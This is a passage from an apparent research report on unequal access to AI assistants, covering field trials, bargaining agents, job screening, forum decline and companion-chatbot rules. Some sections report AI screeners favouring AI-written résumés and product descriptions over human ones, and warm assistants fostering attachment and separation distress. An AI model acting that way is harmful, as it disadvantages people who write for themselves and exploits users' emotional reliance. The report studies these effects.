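The most capable model may not be on sale to anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

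The case for such restrictions is strong when a model could help people break into computers, and non-users also benefit if their bank's software is repaired before criminals have the same tool. But the company decides who gets the model first, and a hospital network in Kenya may need software repairs just as urgently and have no connection to anyone at Anthropic. In this instance the public waited about two months. If delays become longer or the safeguards divert more requests, organisations could have unequal access even in countries where everybody can afford a subscription.

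### Will the gap close by itself?

The best argument that AI assistants will reach everyone is that AI is getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a developer $13 in computing this year would cost $1 next year and about 8 cents the year after. It would soon cost very little to give everyone on Earth an assistant as good as the ones people pay for today.

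Adoption can rise quickly when a good free assistant appears. After DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, China's adoption rate rose from 8% to 20% within months, while the American rate stayed at around 25%.

However, more than nine in ten Chinese people were already online, and DeepSeek worked well in their language. Where people lack internet access or an assistant that works well in their language, cheaper computing removes only a small part of the cost. Suppose a year's use of an assistant requires $50 for a phone, $60 for mobile data and $13 for computing. If computing falls to $1, the total drops by about a tenth, from $123 to $111, which is probably still too much for someone who couldn't afford $123.

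Cheaper computing will not bring electricity to the 11% of people in poorer countries who lack it, or literacy to those who cannot read. Microsoft estimates that 48.2% of people in poorer countries have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in richer ones. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, management and institutions as further obstacles. Assistants that people can talk to may reduce the need for some reading and digital skills, but only in languages that the assistants handle well.

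Epoch AI's estimate concerns a fixed level of performance, but the best assistants keep improving, and people with money buy the newest. If free users always got what subscribers had a year earlier, their assistants would improve every year but stay a year behind. For a mother who wants to understand a medicine label, that delay would stop mattering once the free version could read labels reliably. It could keep mattering to Joseph however good the free version gets, because he is bidding against firms with the newest model.

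## Does access help everyone equally?

Even if everyone had the same assistant, some people would gain more from it than others, and a few might end up worse off. In studies where an assistant helped with a narrow, well-defined job, the weakest workers usually gained the most. But in a trial where business owners could ask an assistant about anything, the weaker businesses did worse with it than without it.

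### From access to results

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes five stages from an AI model to its economic effects: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what is possible. Access lets people use it, but creates no economic value by itself. Adoption means building AI into everyday work. This is a stricter test than Microsoft's adoption rate, which counts even a single use. Diffusion is the spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries, and its pattern affects productivity and jobs.

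People can drop out at every stage. Suppose a model writes excellent bids for council contracts, but only in English. A roofer who speaks another language drops out at the first stage, and one without a reliable connection drops out at the second. Joseph has a connection, but he may not know what to ask or may have kept no past bids for the assistant to learn from. The panel lists other obstacles to adoption, such as upfront costs, doubts about the return and resistance to change. If large roofing firms overcome these and small ones don't, assistants will spread unevenly through the trade. Finally, a firm that wins more contracts gains little if it can't find enough roofers to do the work.

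The last stage often depends on things other than AI. In India, software has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind patients who are accurately diagnosed but not treated. The panel says the screening, combined with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment, saved thousands of people from preventable blindness.

### When the weakest workers gain most

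In *Generative AI at Work* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Of these agents, 1,636 got a tool built on GPT-3, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

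The tool raised the number of problems that agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, from about 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six months.

The tool's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Newcomers therefore saw suggestions modelled on what an expert would type, while experts mostly saw suggestions that matched what they already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

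Managers decided who got the tool and when, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's work after getting the tool with the change among agents who did not yet have it. They also checked whether weak agents improved only because they were recovering from a bad month, and found little sign of this.

The researchers tested for practical dependence by looking at times when the tool broke down. During these outages, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it, and the gain was larger after several months of use. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely, perhaps because they had seen how customers responded. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, and they cover only how long chats took, not whether agents solved the problems. Still, the result differs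 from that for the Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary ChatGPT and then did worse without it.

### When weaker businesses do worse

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found a very different pattern among 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms, car washes and cybercafes. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser any question over WhatsApp. The others got a written business guide, a kind of help owners seldom use. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

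On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the researchers had planned to compare businesses by how well they were doing before the trial. Performance rose by about 15% in the stronger half and fell by about 8% in the weaker half. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a fall of nearly 10% for the weaker half.

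If those percentages applied to one owner making $100 a month and another making $300, the first would make $92 and the second would make $345. The second owner would then make 3.75 times as much as the first, up from 3 times.

The weaker half's loss is better established than the stronger half's gain. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.15 to −0.03 standard deviations. The interval for the gain runs from −0.02 to 0.38, so the true effect could be zero.

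Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar answers. A computer model that used the questions to predict which half an owner was in did no better than chance. The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and the difference between the groups seems to come from which ones they acted on. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the adviser and about 51% of those with it mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. A discount that attracts no extra customers reduces revenue. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business. One car wash introduced a popular new detergent, and a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories.

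Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at picking out useful advice. This is plausible, but their analysis was exploratory, and money could be part of the explanation. The weaker owners already had lower revenue and profit, and an owner without savings can cut prices but may not be able to buy the detergent or the gaming accessories. Advertising also costs money, though, so this can't be the full explanation. A trial that gave some of the weaker owners cash along with the adviser could help separate the two explanations.

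### What separates the two cases

| | Customer support | Kenyan businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | The customer, by asking a question | The owner, who could work on anything |
| Who can judge the advice? | The agent, who soon sees how the customer responds | The owner, who may wait weeks to see an effect on sales |
| What does acting on it cost? | Sending a message | Lower prices, or money for stock and advertising |

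The support tool also gave no suggestions when it had too little data on a topic, so its developer had already done some of the filtering for agents.

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term *judgement burden* for the expertise learners need to tell good AI output from bad before they can learn from it. Weaker students know less about the subject, so they are worse at telling the difference. They should therefore gain more than stronger students from a tutor that filters the output for them.

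Dang and Nguyen tested this idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024–25, students got AI-generated podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides, all checked by a tutor, for one half of the course. The researchers compared that year's exam marks with the previous year's, and used the other half of the course to estimate what would have happened without the materials. Marks on the 50-point scale were 2.34 points higher than expected, and about three-quarters of this gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students.

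This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because no students got unchecked AI materials for comparison. Any extra study guide might have helped the weakest students. Students may also have moved revision time from the half of the course that had no new materials. Each year had only 85 students, and the average gain became less certain when the researchers left out the previous year's lowest marks.

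### A Nigerian tutoring programme

Human support was also a large part of a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). Pupils aged about 15 entered a lottery for an after-school English programme in June and July 2024. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4.

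Their teachers had three days of training. They started each session with a prepared prompt that told the assistant to teach instead of just giving answers, and then walked around the room to keep pupils on task. The schools supplied computer labs, and the programme continued through power cuts and internet failures.

Lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the ordinary school English exam, which the researchers did not design. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

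The pupils who lost the lottery got no after-school programme. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of an assistant, a trained teacher and up to 18 hours of extra English, and it can't show how much was due to the assistant. Also, 36% of the lottery winners and 50% of the other pupils missed the final test. The effect remained positive after the researchers adjusted for the missing tests, but it fell by half when they left out the largest school.

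Pupils at every level benefited, but those with higher earlier marks or from better-off homes gained more. For many poorer pupils, this was one of the first times they had used a computer. So a programme with plenty of human support can help all pupils and still widen the gap between them.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

In many Kenyan clinics, patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a doctor. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial with 103 of these officers at 16 clinics. About half had software that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes, which cost about 4 cents per patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the software used GPT-4o, and that one clinician said it caught a child's illness that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

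Experts judged that officers with the software wrote better notes and treatment plans. But among the 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days about as often with the software (2.2%) as without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the software, but this could have been due to chance. The researchers could also have missed a real benefit, because treatment rarely failed in either group. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

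*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients did not report significantly better results.

The benefit may have been lost partly because officers in the trial often didn't follow the software's advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Some officers may have misjudged the advice, while others may have had practical reasons that the notes didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

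### Narrower among users, wider overall

An assistant can make its users more equal while making the whole population less equal. In a town with 100 workers, for example, 20 might have office jobs and use an assistant, which helps the weaker ones most. The other 80 work in shops and on farms and don't use one.

| | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 stronger office workers | $40,000 | $42,000 | +5% |
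| 10 weaker office workers | $30,000 | $36,000 | +20% |
| 80 other workers | $20,000 | $20,000 | 0% |

Among the office workers, the income gap shrinks from $10,000 to $6,000. But their average income rises from $35,000 to $39,000, so the gap between them and everyone else grows from $15,000 to $19,000. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. The whole town's coefficient rises from about 0.11 to 0.13.

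A study of the office alone would correctly find that the assistant reduced inequality there. The town as a whole becomes less equal because the people who got the assistant were already better off, as Danish ChatGPT users were before ChatGPT existed. If the other 80 workers could also use an assistant and gained 20%, the coefficient would fall to about 0.09, below its starting value. This assumes they would benefit as the weaker office workers did. If they were self-employed and responded like the weaker Kenyan business owners, access would make the town even less equal.

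The example also assumes that the office workers' gains cost the others nothing, which may be wrong if they compete for the same customers.

### Pay, firms and countries

Workers who get more done don't necessarily earn more. In the customer-support study, managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so a faster agent might have earned more. But the company could instead have raised its targets and kept the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't tell which happened.

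National data conflict. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a Danish study that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It also cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The panel sees this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, whom AI might affect first in any country.

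Small savings in time could help explain the Danish result. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations in which users said that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. An employer may not notice if a worker spends that hour on other tasks or a longer lunch, and is unlikely to change anyone's pay because of it.

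The panel thinks that AI may narrow differences in skill within a task but widen the gaps between firms, regions and countries, and between workers and owners of capital. Studies such as the one on customer support provide direct evidence for the first claim. The second is closer to a forecast. Economic studies of AI mostly cover large firms and formal jobs, so they provide little evidence about a market trader in Lagos or a farmer in Laos.

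### Would newer models change the results?

All these trials used models that are now old.

| Study | Model or product | Period | Who gained most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 | 2020–21 | The least skilled agents |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | Probably the stronger businesses; the weaker ones did worse |
| De Simone and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4 | 2024 | Stronger and better-off pupils, though all levels gained |
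| Dang and Nguyen | NotebookLM | 2024–25 | The lowest-scoring students |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2025 | No significant change in treatment failure |

A better model makes fewer mistakes, which should help people who can't spot them. In Kenya, though, the adviser's suggestions were often sensible in general but wrong for a particular shop. The model had only what the owner had typed into WhatsApp. A newer assistant with access to the owner's accounts and nearby shops' prices might advise against a ruinous discount. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East suggests giving AI this kind of information, but the owner would first need written records, which struggling businesses may be less likely to keep.

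Better models could also help the strongest users most. The same article mentions evidence that AI coding tools benefit the most experienced developers most, the reverse of the pattern in customer support. A more capable model alone would not have helped the Kenyan patients whose clinicians already had good advice but didn't follow it.

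## Can people without an assistant be harmed by other people's use?

When a rival roofer starts using an assistant, Joseph may only miss a benefit that his rival gets, or he may end up worse off than before. Being worse off is the more serious complaint, and it depends on whether he and his rival want something that only one of them can have.

### Missing a benefit and suffering a loss

Suppose two equally good applicants compete for one job, and each has a 50% chance. One of them starts using an assistant, which raises her chance to 60%. Only one person can get the job, so the other applicant's chance falls to 40%, although his application is as good as before.

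Suppose a researcher uses an assistant to discover a better asthma medicine. A patient who has never used AI can take it too. If it reaches rich countries first, patients elsewhere go without it for a few years, but they are no worse off than if nobody had discovered it.

A non-user has suffered a loss, rather than just missed a benefit, if they are worse off than they would have been if nobody had an assistant. By this test, the applicant has suffered a loss and the asthma patient has not. The difference matters especially to people who avoid AI by choice, because they can turn down a benefit but can't opt out of a loss caused by other people's use.

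| | First applicant's chance | Second applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has an assistant | 50% | 50% |
| Only the first has one | 60% | 40% |
| Both have one | 50% | 50% |

If two applicants for the same job each pay $20 for an assistant, their chances of getting it are the same as before, and each has $20 less. Real competitions can differ from this example, because better applications might help the employer choose the right person or help both applicants find other jobs.

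Other people's use could harm non-users by at least four routes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | How a non-user could lose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The other side's AI gets a better price | Experiments |
| Selection by machines | An AI that screens applications prefers AI-written ones | Experiments, plus field data on how human employers reacted to AI-written letters |
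| Required use | An organisation closes its phone line or front desk | Mostly argument |
| Shared resources | Users stop visiting or contributing to public websites | Field data on the decline, but little on harm to non-users |

### Bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent with $100 to spend then haggled on their behalf without consulting them again.

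The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know how the versions differed or which one would lead to real exchanges.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, got worse terms than people with Opus. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

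Participants showed little sign of noticing. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but the group was also too small to rule out a real preference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, so people with a weak model could not easily make up for it with tougher instructions.

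Nobody lost money because someone else had a stronger model, since Anthropic honoured only the deals from a market where everyone had Opus. Anthropic also sells both models, and this result helps it promote the more expensive one.

The experiment is better evidence of unequal gains than of losses. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted $30. At $38 she is $8 better off than if she had kept the bike, although with Opus as her agent she would have been $35 better off. AI has harmed her only if she would have got more than $38 in a market without AI. Everyone in the experiment had an agent, so it can't show how people who bargain for themselves would do.

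Other experiments also find that the weaker agent gets a worse deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer purchases and found that buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's, or about $10 more on a $500 fridge. The paper raises the concern that ordinary shoppers will use small models on their own devices while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud.

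Weak AI agents sometimes accept deals that are worse than no deal, even when they could walk away. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between companies in a supply chain. With the weakest group of models, one side or the other accepted a loss-making contract in 22.4% of deals, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. As cheap models improve, they may stop making such mistakes but still get worse prices than the leading models.

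### Selection by machines

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer things described by a language model to things described by people. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then had to recommend one item from each pair, such as a product to buy or a paper for a literature review. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

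If the AI descriptions were simply better, people should prefer them too, so the researchers asked 13 research assistants to choose between descriptions without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

| Chose GPT-4's description over the human one | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The models favored GPT-4's writing more than people did in all three categories, and the gap was by far the largest for products. When GPT-3.5 had written the descriptions, the gap disappeared for films. Only six people judged each category, so the human figures are rough.

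Laurito and colleagues warn that this preference could create a "gate tax". Sellers would have to pay for a good assistant just to stop other people's assistants from passing them over.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggests that the models may be responding to something other than AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that this could be style. They argue that treating a style of writing as evidence of a better product is still a mistake and harms people in the same way. The cause could matter to Joseph, however, because if the models are responding to style, he might learn to imitate it without using an assistant.

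*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results and found no clear sign that models favoured their own writing over other models' writing, though the analysis could have missed a preference smaller than about four percentage points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time. If this holds elsewhere, an applicant with one good assistant has an advantage over an applicant without one, whichever AI model is judging.

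#### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran similar experiments on hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several models write new versions, and then asked the models to compare the résumés. Most models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

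The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If a human-written résumé had a 20% chance, one written with the employer's model would have about a 25% to 32% chance. The disadvantage for human-written résumés was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting.

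AI screening can also be erratic. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave small open models the résumés of 102 invented candidates. Changing the presentation but not the facts altered the outcome of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. The changes included AI polish, extra words and the kind of jumbled text that file conversion can produce. For one model, jumbled text altered more outcomes than polish did. Presentation can therefore change which candidate ranks higher, but the study does not show that AI-written résumés usually win.

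It is unclear whether the newest models share the preference for AI-written text, because the models that Laurito and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested are now at least about two years old. More recent tests of whether models favour their own writing have had mixed results. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study of 20 models in which eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. But a model that doesn't favour its own text over other models' could still prefer AI-written text to Joseph's.

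#### A real job market

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed more than 5 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short online jobs. The applications came from before and after April 2023, when the site introduced a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Only workers on a plan costing at least $8.95 a month could use the button, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

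Before the tool existed, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back, perhaps because the match showed that they had read it carefully. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It fell for letters written without the tool as well as for those written with it. People who still tailored their letters by hand could therefore expect less benefit from doing so, because employers couldn't tell their letters from those written with the tool.

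Employers paid more attention to workers' records instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22%. This could help an established worker who avoids AI, but it makes it harder for a newcomer with no record to get a callback. If the council reacted the same way to many polished bids, Joseph's past roofing work might count for more.

Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, though this estimate was fragile. Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviewing or hiring, so if users did gain, other workers probably lost some callbacks. The 5% could also overstate the gain, because it comes from comparing workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. In the contest between two applicants, the same comparison would show a gap of 20 percentage points, although the user gained only 10 and the other applicant lost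 10.

GPT-4 came out a month before the button, so it may explain part of the change. The employers were also people, so this is evidence about AI-written applications, not AI screening. Laurito and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found a preference for AI-written text, but so far only in experiments and simulations.

### Required use

An organisation can harm people without an assistant by making one the only way to reach it. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that takes appointments only through an assistant. The organisation makes that decision, but other people's use of assistants can encourage it.

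Suppose a clinic's phone line costs $40,000 a year and handles 20,000 calls, or $2 per call. Patients then start booking through an assistant, and calls fall to 2,000. If the line still costs the same to run, each call now costs $20, and the clinic closes the line. The patients who switched meant no harm, but together they made the line too expensive to keep.

An elderly man who can't use the assistant might have to ask his daughter to book his appointment, and so tell her what is wrong. Someone who objects to AI would have to use it anyway or go without seeing a doctor. More people would be shut out in poorer countries, where internet access is less common, unless the assistant also worked by ordinary phone call.

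Using an assistant can also become necessary when no rule requires it. Freelancers did not have to use the cover-letter button, and roofers don't have to write their bids with an assistant, but people who lose enough work by refusing may feel that they have no real choice. Unlike people who depend on a phone line that has closed, they can still apply without AI and sometimes win the work.

Moving a service to an assistant can also help people. A clinic that answers in ten languages at midnight might reach patients who could never get through by phone. The move causes harm only when the service removes the older ways of reaching it, such as a phone line.

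The case for this route rests mainly on reasoning about what organisations might do. To measure the harm, researchers would need to find organisations that have replaced a service staffed by people with an assistant, and follow the people who used to rely on that service.

### Shared resources

When a programmer asks a question on a public forum, other people can find the answers for years. An assistant's answer usually stays in a private conversation. As more people ask assistants instead of forums, those without an assistant may find less help online.

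The sharpest decline is at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), people posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. The 1,442 questions in July 2026 were less than 1% of the monthly peak in 2014.

AI is not the only cause. The number of questions asked each year had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderators. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing the site with similar ones where ChatGPT was less likely to replace people, such as its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums. It estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15.6% by June 2023. Posts received about as many votes as before, which suggests that the questions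 people stopped asking were not only trivial ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, doubt such estimates, including a later one of 25% for Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

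They also ran the same analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. This often produced changes as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after the launch, but those communities were already declining at about that rate. AI-written posts increased slightly more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, but not by enough to hide even the smallest fall that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

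This is a good reason to distrust small estimates from ChatGPT's first months, but existing trends alone are less likely to explain a 92% fall at Stack Overflow in three years. Programming questions may suit assistants unusually well, since a programmer can often check an answer by running the code. A forum's decline can also speed up once it starts, because people stop asking questions when fewer experts are there to answer.

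#### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Reference sites can lose readers even when people don't open an assistant. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results across the United States. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google did not yet show these answers. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

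Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits from search engines would have fallen by about 12% to 14%.

People who don't use an assistant could be harmed if Wikipedia gets worse because assistant users visit it less, though its articles remain free to read in the meantime. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports a warning from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. Pew Research Center says the foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were down about 8% from the year before. Evidence of less editing is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study of ChatGPT's launch that found clearer signs of falling readership than of falling contributions.

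#### Has the knowledge gone or moved?

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that the decline of Stack Overflow does not prove that people are producing less knowledge. Programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. They may also use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the results.

However, someone without an assistant cannot find knowledge that has moved into other people's private chats. A developer might use some of those chats to improve its assistant, but that helps only the people who use it.

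Non-users can also still search Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions for help with old problems, but they may find nothing about software released this year. Programmers who avoid assistants are therefore the people most directly at risk, but they are probably a small and shrinking group. The Reddit results suggest that people who want advice about a lease or a tax form can still find others to ask.

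### Benefits that reach non-users

Other people's use can also help non-users. In India, patients didn't need an assistant of their own to benefit from the software that screened them for eye disease. Some public forums may gain too. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that Google's AI answers, which often link to Reddit, raised comments by 12% in the communities they drew on.

The benefits and losses may fall on different people. If assistants help roofers write clearer bids, the council may choose better firms and repair more schools for the same money. Local families would each gain a little, while Joseph would lose contracts. Even if the total benefit exceeded his loss, he would be worse off unless someone compensated him.

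Whether a non-user benefits overall depends partly on how often they compete with users. A retired teacher who has never tried an assistant isn't competing for jobs and may benefit from new medicines, but would suffer if the clinic closed its phone line. Joseph can still phone the clinic, but he bids every month against firms that use assistants.

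## What reduces dependence and unequal access?

Making assistants less relationship-seeking by default has the best evidence of any measure against emotional dependence. Several governments now require reminders, time limits or age checks, but the case for these rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Free subscriptions help people who can't afford an assistant, though what they gain depends on the support that comes with the subscription. Some measures both reduce dependence and widen access, while others improve one and worsen the other.

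### Changing the assistant

#### A plainer default

The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested this directly by randomly assigning people a warm or a cold assistant. People with the cold versions felt less distress when separated from their assistant and found it just as helpful.

The warm versions were still 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session, but the gap was closing by about 0.36 points a session. At that rate, it would have disappeared after 11 more sessions, or about two weeks.

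Making an AI less warm doesn't always reduce attachment, however. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, so slightly cooling a companion that starts above the peak, at +1, could make it more attractive. The typical model from 2025 is below the peak, so cooling it should reduce attachment.

Some companies let users choose between a friendly and a professional tone. Kirk and colleagues warn that this choice matters more than it seems, because the warm versions moved people's view of the assistant 14 points toward "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Many users will never open the settings, so the default still matters.

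#### Training on later outcomes

Developers could train assistants on outcomes from weeks later instead of ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues reported results that support this idea, but they did not train a model this way.

Waiting before choosing a version helps only if the developer measures distress, loneliness or skill. The warm versions still had higher engagement at the end of the month, so a developer that looked only at engagement would have picked them anyway. Counting how often people came back could be worse, because users who are attached to the assistant come back.

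It is also hard to tell which replies affected an outcome such as loneliness, because a score taken at the end of a month follows hundreds of replies, whereas a thumbs-up refers to one. A developer could more simply finish two versions of an assistant, give each to different users for a month and release the one that did less harm. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 24% in the share of people who like an assistant less but want it more would require about 1,700 people per version. That is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though the test would delay each release by a month.

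#### Reminders and time limits

New York requires companion services to tell users they are not talking to a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The services must do so at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and every three hours after that. Such a notice could correct a user's belief that the service is human or interrupt a very long session.

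Very long sessions and the belief that AI is conscious don't seem to be the usual problems. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial talked for five to ten minutes each weekday, less than three and a half hours over the whole month. Some became attached without having a session anywhere near three hours long. Most also believed that AI isn't really conscious, so a notice about what they were talking to would have told them little.

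OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Only a comparison of users with and without these reminders could show whether they work.

Strict time limits would affect more people. The closest evidence is the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. But those users were adults who were paid to stop completely. A teenager who reaches a two-hour limit might see a friend or open another company's chatbot.

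#### Pointing people to each other

An assistant could suggest that Ruth ring her sister. If assistants do harm by replacing human contact, this addresses the cause. In the same two-week trial, some people took their questions to friends and relatives when they had no AI to ask, so at least some of the contact can return. The trial doesn't show that people would follow an assistant's suggestion while they could still talk to the assistant. Someone with nobody to ring might also take the suggestion as a rejection.

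#### Notice before a model retires

Telling users in advance that a model will be removed may make the loss easier to bear, though the evidence is mixed and notice can't prevent dependence. Companies can easily give notice unless a model is dangerous enough to need immediate removal.

### What the laws require

California, New York and China have passed rules on companion chatbots. Two of the five sets of rules below have not yet taken effect.

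| Rules | Whom they protect | Main measures against dependence | Do they reach general-purpose assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Break reminders for minors every three hours | Probably some |
| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Time limits; memory and push notifications off by default | Probably some |
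| New York's first law, since November 2025 | Everyone | "Not a human" notices every three hours | Probably not, if the company sells them mainly for practical help |
| New York's second law, from January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No flattery, claimed emotions or use of older personal information | Yes |
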